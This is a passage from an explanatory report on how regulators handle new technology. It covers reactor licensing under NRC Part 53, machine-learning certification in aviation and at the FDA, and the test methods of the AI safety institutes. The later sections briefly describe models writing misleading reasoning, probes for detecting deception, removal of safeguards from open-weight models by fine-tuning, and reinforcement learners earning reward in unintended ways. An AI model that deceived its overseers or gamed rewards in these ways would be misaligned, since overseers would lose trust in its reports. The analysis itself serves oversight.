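The Breakthrough Institute made the opposite criticism of the proposal, arguing that the NRC was setting stricter standards than Congress intended and had never defined the "adequate protection" that the law requires. The institute thought the right standard was the one Congress had set in the Clean Air Act, an "ample margin of safety" against radioactive emissions. The NRC answered that Congress had explicitly authorised the new framework and that the Clean Air Act did not limit the agency's power to write one.

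Supporters of the risk-based approach point out that the old rules also depended on judgement. Somebody in the 1960s chose the large pipe break as the accident to design for, and Three Mile Island showed the weakness of that choice. A PRA at least records the assumptions, so a reviewer can question a particular failure rate. The Rasmussen study shows that a PRA can identify neglected dangers even when its overall risk estimate is unreliable.

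The best way to meet the critics' concerns is therefore to use the calculation to find weaknesses while keeping some protections that do not depend on it. NEI 18-04 does this with its fixed 25 rem test, and Part 53 with its own dose limit and defence-in-depth requirement.

### Who has used the new rule

No company appears to have filed a full application under Part 53 by early December 2026, though one may have done so without publicity. The nearest case is AMPERA, a start-up designing a thorium-fuelled reactor that fits in a shipping container. According to Tomorrow's World Today (2026), it told the NRC on 23 February that it wanted to begin the licensing process, and welcomed Part 53 as a way to avoid explaining how its technology differed from older reactors. The commissioners approved the rule a month later.

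Seven months is a short time in reactor licensing, and companies already partway through a Part 50 review have little reason to start again. Part 53 also covers only commercial plants, so the University of Illinois could not use it when it applied on 31 March to build a small helium-cooled research reactor (NRC 2026). Other companies may be waiting to see which route is easiest. In October the NRC amended both Part 50 and Part 53 so that a company can rely on an earlier authorisation of its design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026) expects another framework, Part 57.

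The staff also have experience using Part 50. They took 14 months to review the construction application for Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt. The review for its successor, Hermes 2, took just over 10 months because they already knew the design. The first company to apply under Part 53 will have no precedent to follow.

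## Machine learning meets the rules for aircraft and medical devices, 2018 to 2026

Reactor engineers can calculate a plant's risk from tests of individual parts, such as valves and pumps. A neural network has no comparable parts, only weights set by training. Regulators began to face this problem in earnest at the end of the 2010s. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor interpreting them. In 2019 the aviation industry set up a committee to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft. Aviation regulators struggled mainly with how to check a network before approving it, while the FDA struggled mainly with how to handle changes to a network after approval.

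### A landing alarm that learns its rule

DO-178, the aviation software standard, relies on tracing requirements to code and tests. The landing alarm described earlier follows the rule "A and (B or C)", where A means "below 500 feet", B "gear up" and C "flaps not set". Suppose that, instead of programming this rule, engineers show a tiny neural network thousands of landings, each labelled "alarm" or "no alarm", and a training program adjusts its weights until the answers match. It might arrive at this formula, in which A, B and C are 1 when true and 0 when false:

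total = 4.1A + 2.3B + 1.9C − 5.2

The alarm sounds when the total is above zero. Below 500 feet with the gear up, the total is 4.1 + 2.3 − 5.2 = 1.2, so the alarm sounds. Above 500 feet with the gear up and the flaps not set, the total is −1.0, so the alarm stays silent. The formula gives the right answer in all eight combinations.

A reviewer cannot trace the 2.3 to a requirement of its own. A second training run might produce 6.0, 2.8, 3.1 and −7.4, which also gives eight right answers. The requirement constrains the four numbers together, but no single number corresponds to a part of it. An engineer can still check every case by hand in this example, but not for a network that reads a small colour photograph. A photograph of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 input numbers, and the network may pass them through millions of weights. Nobody could write the detailed requirements for recognising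 a runway sign either, because nobody can list the pixel patterns that make one up.

Structural coverage, the measure of how much of the code the tests exercise, fails in a different way. The hand-written alarm needs four tests to meet MC/DC, the strictest criterion. The network's code contains one decision, whether the total is above zero, so two tests are enough. If training went badly and the weight for the flaps were 1.0 instead of 1.9, an aircraft flying low with its flaps not set would get a total of −0.1, and the alarm would stay silent. A tester who tried "low with the gear up" and "low with everything in order" would see two correct answers, report complete coverage and miss the fault.

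Code coverage is even less informative for larger networks, because most of their code is loops that multiply and add, and every input runs through all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input exercised 100 per cent of a network's code. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which the coverage criteria do not cover.

DO-178C has a provision for tables of numbers, such as configuration files, that a manufacturer loads separately from the program. The manufacturer must verify all the behaviour that results from the table, which is practical for a short list of settings but would be infeasible if the table held a large network's weights.

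### Learning assurance

In July 2019 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began a ten-month project with Daedalean, a Swiss company building vision systems for aircraft, to find a substitute for tracing. They proposed "learning assurance", which shifts the burden of proof from the code to the data and training. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA as saying that the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a network trained on samples would also perform well on data it had not seen.

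Traditional development follows a V shape. Engineers work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other, testing each stage against the requirements. The project inserted another V for learning, which made a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps. For a network that reads runway signs, they would go roughly as follows:

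1. Engineers write down which signs the network must read, from what distance, in what light and how reliably.
2. They collect and label images to match, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the measures of success and the network designs to try.
4. They train several networks and use the validation set to pick one.
5. They run that network on the test set, which had no part in training, and study its failures.
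6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one used for training.
7. They check that the converted network is still as accurate, and fast enough.
8. They verify independently that the data matched the requirements and that the team used them properly throughout.

Ordinary system testing follows. The test set is kept separate because repeated use makes its results unreliable. If a team tries ten equally good networks on 100 images, and each is right 95 per cent of the time, the best will typically score about 98 per cent by luck alone. Cima and colleagues warn that teams lose their guarantee unless they control such comparisons carefully.

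A good test score also applies only to conditions like those in the test images. As with the reactor valves, engineers need about 3,000 error-free tests to show an error rate below one in 1,000, but fog or a new style of lettering on the signs can invalidate the result. Applicants therefore have to define the conditions in which the network may operate. The EASA and Daedalean project also studied monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs in flight.

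Like the FDA's early treatment of recombinant proteins, the approach relies on evidence about the process. The project also gave EASA's staff experience before the agency received any formal application. But it made EASA somewhat dependent on an interested party, since seven of the report's 13 authors worked for Daedalean, which hoped to sell such systems. The report includes a disclaimer that it is not binding on future approvals.

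### How a network can pass the existing rules

Dmitriev and colleagues found that a network can meet the existing standards if its failure would have only a minor effect, the category assigned design assurance level (DAL) D. Their method puts training outside the software process and brings in the finished network as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed specification from which programmers write code. At DAL C and above, reviewers have to check and trace those requirements. DAL D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the network can pass without anyone examining its internals. The manufacturer needs only the broader written requirements, tests against them and ordinary record-keeping.

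The same researchers, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, tried this on a small scale in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. They trained a network to find runway signs and imagined three uses for it. The network needs DAL D if it only reads signs aloud to a pilot, DAL C if it warns the pilot and then brakes the aircraft, and DAL B or A if it guides an aircraft with no pilot.

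The researchers used 500 images from a flight simulator, covering four airports, and about 50 frames from videos such as cockpit footage on YouTube. Early versions did worse on the test images than on the validation images. The team traced the failures mostly to too few examples of particular conditions and to labelling mistakes, the kind of error that learning assurance is supposed to catch. The final network detected more than 99 per cent of signs, against a target of 95 per cent that the team had chosen for illustration.

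If the network detected 99 per cent of signs and its errors were independent, an aircraft that passed 20 signs on its way to the runway would miss at least one on nearly one trip in five. That is acceptable when a pilot can also see the signs, but not when the aircraft steers itself. There is also little evidence from real airports. Even a perfect score on 50 real images would be consistent with a true error rate of nearly 6 per cent. The case study shows that the paperwork for DAL D can be done, but it shows much less about how well the network would work in service.

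For DAL C, the researchers were considering running dissimilar networks side by side, so that each would need only DAL D. But two networks trained on similar images may make the same mistakes, as separately written programs did in the 1980s. Other ideas were to measure which neurons the tests activate and to raise an alert in flight when activity leaves the range recorded in testing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have now shown compatibility with conventional methods up to DAL C for certain uses, including runway signs, but finds that standard verification is insufficient above that level.

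### The committee's standard

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which co-wrote DO-178, run the joint committee that began work in 2019. Its first publication, in April 2021, described assumptions in the existing standards that machine learning did not meet. The standards expected engineers to design from knowledge, in a form other people could read, and to write code that could be traced back to a requirement.

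The committee's main product will be a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a chip design for neural networks, predicts that regulators will accept it as a means of compliance. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target date of 31 December 2026, still lists the standard as a draft and shows another meeting on 7 December. If the committee meets that target, the work will have taken roughly seven years, about as long as the revision that produced DO-178C.

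The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. The network must not keep learning in service. A manufacturer must assess what would happen if the system failed, and cannot use the standard if that assessment requires more than DAL C. The first issue does not cover security or human factors.

Within those limits, the committee draws a boundary around the model and the data processing it needs, and calls the result a "machine learning constituent". The new rules apply inside the boundary, and the old standards still govern the rest of the aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error, whereas a DO-178 reviewer expects a program to meet its requirements every time.

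A second issue is meant to cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps for that method at the end of June 2027.

### Europe's rules and language models

EASA has worked alongside the committee, first publishing non-binding concept papers and then turning them into rules. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It applies only to machine learning, including the deep neural networks now in common use. EASA promises to consider large language models later, as a type of "hybrid" AI. It can already refer to the guidance in individual certification projects, so manufacturers do not have to wait for the final rules.

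On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed its first general requirements for AI, partly to implement the European Union's AI Act in aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, names the 2024 paper as its basis, so the proposal's scope was already 20 months old. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI would follow. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not published its responses by its September conference. A second proposal is meant to apply the requirements to each part of aviation.

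On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement does not mention language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, explains that the draft covers them and allows off-the-shelf models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still called language models an emerging technology. EASA's draft guidance therefore covers language models, but its proposed requirements do not.

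Learning assurance suits language models poorly. The W-shaped process was designed for applicants who chose the training data, can show that the data represent the conditions of use, and kept a separate test set. An airline that buys a language model has done none of this. The supplier trained it on a vast amount of text without a specific use in mind, and may not disclose which text. The range of questions a mechanic might type is also much harder to describe than the range of signs at an airport.

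Airlines are still interested in these tools. The agenda for a conference held by EASA (2025) included a Lufthansa project on a language model that helps with troubleshooting. An EASA paper suggests that such a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces. A mechanic who looks up each suggestion in the approved manual would meet this condition, but may stop looking after 200 good suggestions. The same paper warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

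The June draft would also have EASA weigh a system's benefits, where certification has traditionally counted only the harm a failed system could do. Under the draft's "net safety benefit", a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for a reduction of one assurance level, except where its failure would be among the most catastrophic. A warning system might then move from DAL B to DAL C, the highest level the new industry standard covers. That would help a system that prevents many accidents and causes few, but it would lower the evidence required in the same cases where *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* finds the usual methods inadequate.

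### Medical software that changes after approval

The FDA had less trouble authorising neural networks, because its device rules never required a reviewer to trace a program's behaviour to individual lines of code. It could judge a network by its results. In the trial behind IDx-DR, 900 people with diabetes had their eyes photographed at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87 per cent of those with more than mild diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the rest. The device had no predecessor, so the FDA used a route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device. Later eye-screening programs could use the 510(k) procedure and claim equivalence to IDx-DR. By late 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them through 510(k).

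Regulating changes to the software was harder. A company can often improve a network by retraining it on new data, but retraining may alter every weight. Under the 510(k) rules, a company needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA said it had typically authorised only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input and do not change with use. Locking made software behave like an ordinary device, but if a hospital bought a new scanner and the software became less accurate, the company might need a new application to fix it.

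The FDA's first solution was to assess the company instead of each product. In 2017 it chose nine firms, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily, for a precertification pilot. A firm that showed good practice in areas such as patient safety and cybersecurity would face a lighter review, or none for its lowest-risk products, and would share data on how its software performed in use. Aviation regulation already relied heavily on trusted companies and careful processes, but the device laws required the FDA to judge products. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren and two colleagues questioned whether the agency had the legal power to do this. The FDA could test the idea only on few products and within its existing review routes. It ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach would need new legislation.

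In December 2022, Congress wrote into law a more modest proposal from the 2019 paper, to let companies describe future changes in their original applications. A company does this in a predetermined change control plan, which must set out the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another submission. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

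For example, a company might sell software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from a new brand of X-ray machine, provided that the updated version finds at least 90 per cent of cases in a fixed test set and does no worse on older machines. Detecting pneumonia as well would be a new use and would need a new application. The FDA takes a similar approach in its October 2026 draft on gene editing.

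The 2022 law also addresses one weakness of 510(k). A rival that claims equivalence to a device with such a plan must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, not one its maker changed later. Without this rule, devices could drift from their predecessors even faster than metal hips did. But the plan covers only changes the maker foresaw, and the maker runs the tests used to decide whether an update is released.

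### Generative AI at the FDA

Generative AI is hard to fit into this arrangement because the company selling the product may not control the changes. If a start-up builds a medical chatbot on another firm's language model, the supplier can update or withdraw that model, and the start-up cannot describe changes it doesn't know about. A chatbot is also harder to score than an X-ray tool because it has no fixed set of outputs. In early 2025 the FDA cleared a triage product from Aidoc that was built on a foundation model, a large model trained for many tasks, but the product only flags suspected rib fractures.

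The FDA put these questions to its digital health advisers in November 2024. A year later it asked them about generative AI products for mental health, none of which it had authorised by then.

Many generative tools never undergo FDA review. A 2016 law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a device, if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exclusion, saying it would no longer object to otherwise eligible software merely for giving a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A chatbot that summarises treatment guidelines for doctors and shows its sources may therefore go on sale without review, while one that claims to treat a patient's depression is a device and needs authorisation. The distinction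 is reasonable if doctors check the sources, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient may rarely do so.

### Prudence or lag?

The aviation standard's ceiling at DAL C, which limits how serious the consequences of a failure can be, looks prudent. Testing cannot prove either a network or ordinary software reliable enough for the higher levels. For ordinary software, DO-178 relies on careful tracing instead, but that is missing for networks. The standard's ban on learning in service is also defensible, because a network that keeps changing soon differs from the one the regulator tested. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI also separates "learned" from "learning" systems.

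The argument for the restriction to supervised learning is weaker, because a failure with minor effects is minor however the software learned. The committee's best defence is practical. A supervised network can be scored against known answers, while a reinforcement learner has none and may earn its reward in ways nobody intended. The committee would have to write new objectives for reinforcement learning, and after seven years companies using supervised learning still have no finished standard, so it is better to publish the narrow part first than to make everyone wait.

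The harm from the wait is hard to measure. Companies could use the DAL D route or negotiate requirements for a single project, so the lack of a standard was not a ban. No one has estimated how many accidents a better warning system might have prevented in the meantime.

EASA's choice to base its proposal on the 2024 paper has a clearer drawback, because the requirements will be out of date on the day they take effect unless the final text is broader. EASA can fix this later, since the proposal consists of detailed specifications, which the agency can amend on its own authority after consultation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes the agency's intention to lay a flexible foundation for later technology. Extending the scope to reinforcement learning should be fairly easy, since the same company normally trains the system and seeks the approval. A purchased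 language model is harder for both agencies, because learning assurance and change control plans both require the applicant to know how the model was made and when it will change.

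## What the AI safety institutes' tools assume about AI, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 no government agency licensed the companies that trained large language models, though other businesses were already building products on them. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments wanted to know what the next models would be able to do. By February 2024 Britain, the United States and the European Union had each set up a body to study these models. The tests and rules from this period reflected how companies then built and released AI.

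### Two institutes that test and an office that enforces

Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute is "not a regulator". It does not declare any system safe, its tests have no pass mark, and it has no authority over whether a company releases a model. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access, which the leading companies had promised the taskforce earlier that year.

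The government set the institute four priorities for testing: how far a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire weapons, what harm it might do to society, how well its safeguards resisted attack, and whether people might lose control of it. A public body was to do this work partly because tests touching on national security require very sensitive knowledge.

The United States founded its institute at almost the same time, the day after President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. In August 2024 the institute signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had promised that the two institutes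 would work "in lockstep", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Late in 2024 they published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (EA Crux Project, *US AISI*).

Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the change, and the department told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The voluntary agreements with companies remained in place.

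By October 2026 the center had a third name, because the federal government had begun to call AI "super intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. The description in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the same as the one from 2025.

Changes in who directs the center matter more than its name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing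 its research. The center still issues some documents, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI.

The European Union gave its body legal powers. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set up the AI Office inside the European Commission's digital policy department. Like the institutes, the office develops tests for general-purpose models, but it also investigates suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which came into force in August 2024. According to the encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, only the Commission enforces the Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,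 whichever is higher, and can make it withdraw a model.

This difference affects how each body might end up with rules or tests designed for an older technology. Unlike the NRC, the British and American institutes began with no rules that could become outdated. They had only test methods, staff and agreements with companies, and they could change a test without asking for public comment. The EU normally has to pass another law to change the AI Act.

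Methods and staff can still limit an institute. The British institute inherited the taskforce's researchers and planned to borrow people from AI companies, so its staff knew the companies' current way of building models best. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, classes the institute as an advisory body and describes a platform on which foreign partners can run standardised evaluations. Sharing tests saves effort, but each new partner makes them harder to replace.

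### Pretraining, transformers and scaling laws

Nearly all the language models of this period were transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers, and in each layer a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. In "the pilot read the checklist before she took off", for example, attention can carry information about "pilot" to "she". The final layer gives a probability for every token that might come next.

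During pretraining, the developer runs text through the network and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. Caputo puts the amount of text for leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and use people's ratings of its answers to make it more helpful. These later stages were cheap in 2023, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, according to a review cited by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

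Researchers measure progress in pretraining by the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, the loss on that token is 2.08.

A scaling law relates the average loss to the amount of computation used in training. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that, over the range they studied, the loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 2.08 would fall to 1.85, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 6.4. Another tenfold increase in compute would raise the probability to about one in 5.2. The gains shrink, but they are regular enough to plan around. OpenAI accurately predicted the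 final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from much smaller models.

The law describes the best case, in which the developer increases the training text and the number of weights along with the compute. It predicts a model's loss, not its abilities. Pistillo and colleagues note that abilities rose with compute overall, but sometimes in sudden jumps.

Companies acted on this regularity by using more compute. The amount used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Caputo argues that progress through more compute also suited governments, because it was fairly transparent and predictable and involved only a few large companies.

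### Thresholds counted in arithmetic

Lawmakers based legal thresholds on the scaling laws and set them in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. A FLOP count measures the total amount of computation, not how fast it was done.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above this threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

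Biden's executive order required companies to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's total. No known model had reached that threshold when Pistillo and colleagues wrote. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

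In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations with a training cost above $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

The laws do not all count the same operations, and published estimates usually include only the final pretraining run. The AI Act adds everything the developer does before release to improve the model, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning too. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁴ for generating data and fine-tuning. An outside estimate that counts only pretraining would put the model below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, but its legal total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is above it.

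Compute appealed to lawmakers because the alternatives were worse. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, but a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. A number also leaves less to argue about than a phrase like "highly capable", and outsiders can partly check it against the company's chips and spending. Developers cannot easily stay under the threshold by using less compute, because they would get a weaker model. Training above the threshold is expensive, so the rules do not affect universities and small companies. About 200 models had passed 10²³ FLOP by 2024, and far fewer had passed 10²⁵.

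Britain's institute did not use a threshold because it had no legal duties to impose. For the 2023 summit, the government defined frontier AI by comparing models with the most advanced ones of the day. That definition changes as the technology advances, but a company could not easily use it to work out whether a law applied.

### What each tool takes for granted

The thresholds depend on the assumption that training compute tracks capability. The evidence for this was good when a developer compared pretraining runs from the same period, but it gets weaker over time because algorithms improve. One estimate cited by Pistillo and colleagues is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, after 28 months a developer needs only 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that once took 10²⁶, though the actual time could be anywhere from 15 months to four years.

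Improvements after pretraining further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning could produce gains equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but on some tasks it might perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Pistillo and colleagues accept these limits and recommend using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination. They also want regulators to be able to update it, and the AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the figure without new legislation. Caputo doubts that the European threshold will remain only a filter. The AI Office has limited staff and the Act's other criteria are vague, so in practice the threshold may determine which models get attention.

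Both institutes wanted to test models before public release, which assumed that the weights would stay fixed afterwards. The results apply to the product on sale only if the company does not change it. The FDA made the same assumption when it authorised "locked" medical software, but it could require a new application for a significant change. The institutes had no such power, so a company could update a model without telling them.

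When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a model above the European threshold, in July 2024.

The vetoed California bill tried to deal with this by treating a model as new if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 1 per cent of its original compute would take 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of that threshold. The provision would have missed nearly all the fine-tuning that people did.

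**The model is the unit to test.** The AI Act attaches its systemic-risk duties to a "model", meaning the trained network. People usually use a larger system, in which software gives the model instructions, lets it search the web or run code, and filters its answers. A model that can only chat might explain how to break into a computer. The same model with access to a command line could attempt the break-in and try again after each error.

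Britain's founding paper defined an AI system more broadly, as the complete hardware and software setup, which could contain several models. In practice the institutes often had to supply the software around a model themselves, and their results applied to the combination of model and software they had built. Caputo considers the European wording reasonable for its time but already a liability by early 2025.

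The institutes' tools rest on the assumption that a few weeks of elicitation is enough. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do at its best, for instance by rewording the request, giving examples or supplying tools. Testers working before a release date have little time for it. The British government acknowledged from the start that evaluators might underestimate a system, and listed this problem among its research topics.

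A test that finds a dangerous ability in a model is much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts when asked in the right way. A tester who has found the right way has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing the model succeed in ten attempts, and needs about 100 attempts to raise that to 87 per cent. A tester who has not found the right way may never see it succeed. After release, thousands of users can keep trying for months. The single nail test behind the 787's battery assessment had a similar weakness.

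**Written reasoning can be understood.** Language models solve hard problems more reliably if they first write out intermediate steps. Testers can read these steps to look for signs of deception and to learn why an attempt failed, such as a lack of knowledge, a refusal or a broken tool. This works as long as the model reasons in ordinary language and the text reflects the computation behind the answer. There was some reason to expect models to reason in ordinary language, because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a long calculation usually has to continue through the text it writes. It is much less certain that the text reflects the computation, because a model can write a plausible explanation for an answer it reached in another way.

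Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, and they suit the transformer architecture. To build one that detects false statements, researchers run thousands of true and false sentences through the model and record the numbers at one layer for each sentence. They then find a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for false sentences and low for true ones. In a transformer, they know where to look because each layer adds its results to a running list for every token. Tools that trace how particular attention steps move information are tied even more closely to the transformer's design.

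A probe needs access to a model's internal activations, which testers with only customer access do not have. In 2023 and 2024, probes were mainly research instruments, so the institutes had invested little in them.

### How much depends on the transformer

A new kind of neural network would disrupt the institutes' tools much less than helium-cooled reactors disrupted the NRC's design criteria, because with most of the tools, testers only give the model text and examine its output.

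| Tool | On a network that is not a transformer | On a transformer that its developer scales or releases differently |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The count still works, but 10²⁵ may mean a different level of ability | Can miss ability gained outside the counted operations |
| Question-and-answer tests | Work | Work, but may understate a model with new tools or more time to reason |
| Task tests, such as hacking exercises | Work | Work for the software and tools that testers supplied |
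| A single round of tests before release | Works for the version tested | Goes out of date when the weights or tools change |
| Reading written reasoning | Works if the model reasons in text | Fails if training makes the text misleading |
| Probes and tracing tools | Need refitting, and some need a new design | Need checking, and perhaps refitting, when the weights change |

Researchers had reported scaling patterns in kinds of neural network other than transformers in 2017, so a successor to the transformer might well have its own scaling law. Regulators could then keep a compute threshold and change the number. A basic probe can also work on another kind of network if researchers refit it. Only tools built around the transformer's specific internal mechanisms would have to be designed from scratch.

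The institutes and the AI Office were more exposed to changes in how companies scaled and released transformers. A company could get better results by using more compute after pretraining or each time the model ran. It could also sell the model as an agent, software that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Companies began doing both on a large scale soon afterwards. Neither change requires a new architecture, but each affects several rows of the table.

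The access agreements have a similar weakness, because they assume the most capable models will come from companies willing to sign. An institute can examine a model without an agreement if the developer publishes the weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, which it released in August 2026. But by then anyone else can use it too. In the United States, an executive order now asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

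A test that still runs on a new kind of product can also be more misleading than one that breaks. If a probe requires a layer that a new network lacks, researchers notice immediately. But a question-and-answer test designed for chatbots will still give an agent a score, and the tester can't tell from that score that the agent could have done much better with a web browser and a day to work. The FDA's comparison of the ASR hip with earlier devices had the same defect, because reviewers could complete every step and still miss the hazard.

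## Reasoning models and agents test those assumptions, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, less than eight months after the European Union had created its AI Office. Like earlier language models, o1 was a transformer, but OpenAI had trained it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Over the next two years, companies built such models into agents that could work for hours with a web browser and a command line. These changes tested every assumption behind the institutes' tools, and some held up much better than others.

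### Ability without more pretraining

A developer makes a reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. The model tries a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful chains of reasoning more likely. A user can then get better answers by paying for more inference compute, which lets the model write a longer chain or make many attempts and keep the best one. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains that extra inference did little for models before reinforcement learning made it worthwhile.

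Repeated attempts help most when someone can recognise a right answer. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average has a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 60. If the task is to write code that must pass certain tests, a computer can pick out a successful attempt, but if the task is to write a business plan, nobody may know which of the 60 versions to trust.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, rates them by how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks they can complete. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the figures as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025.

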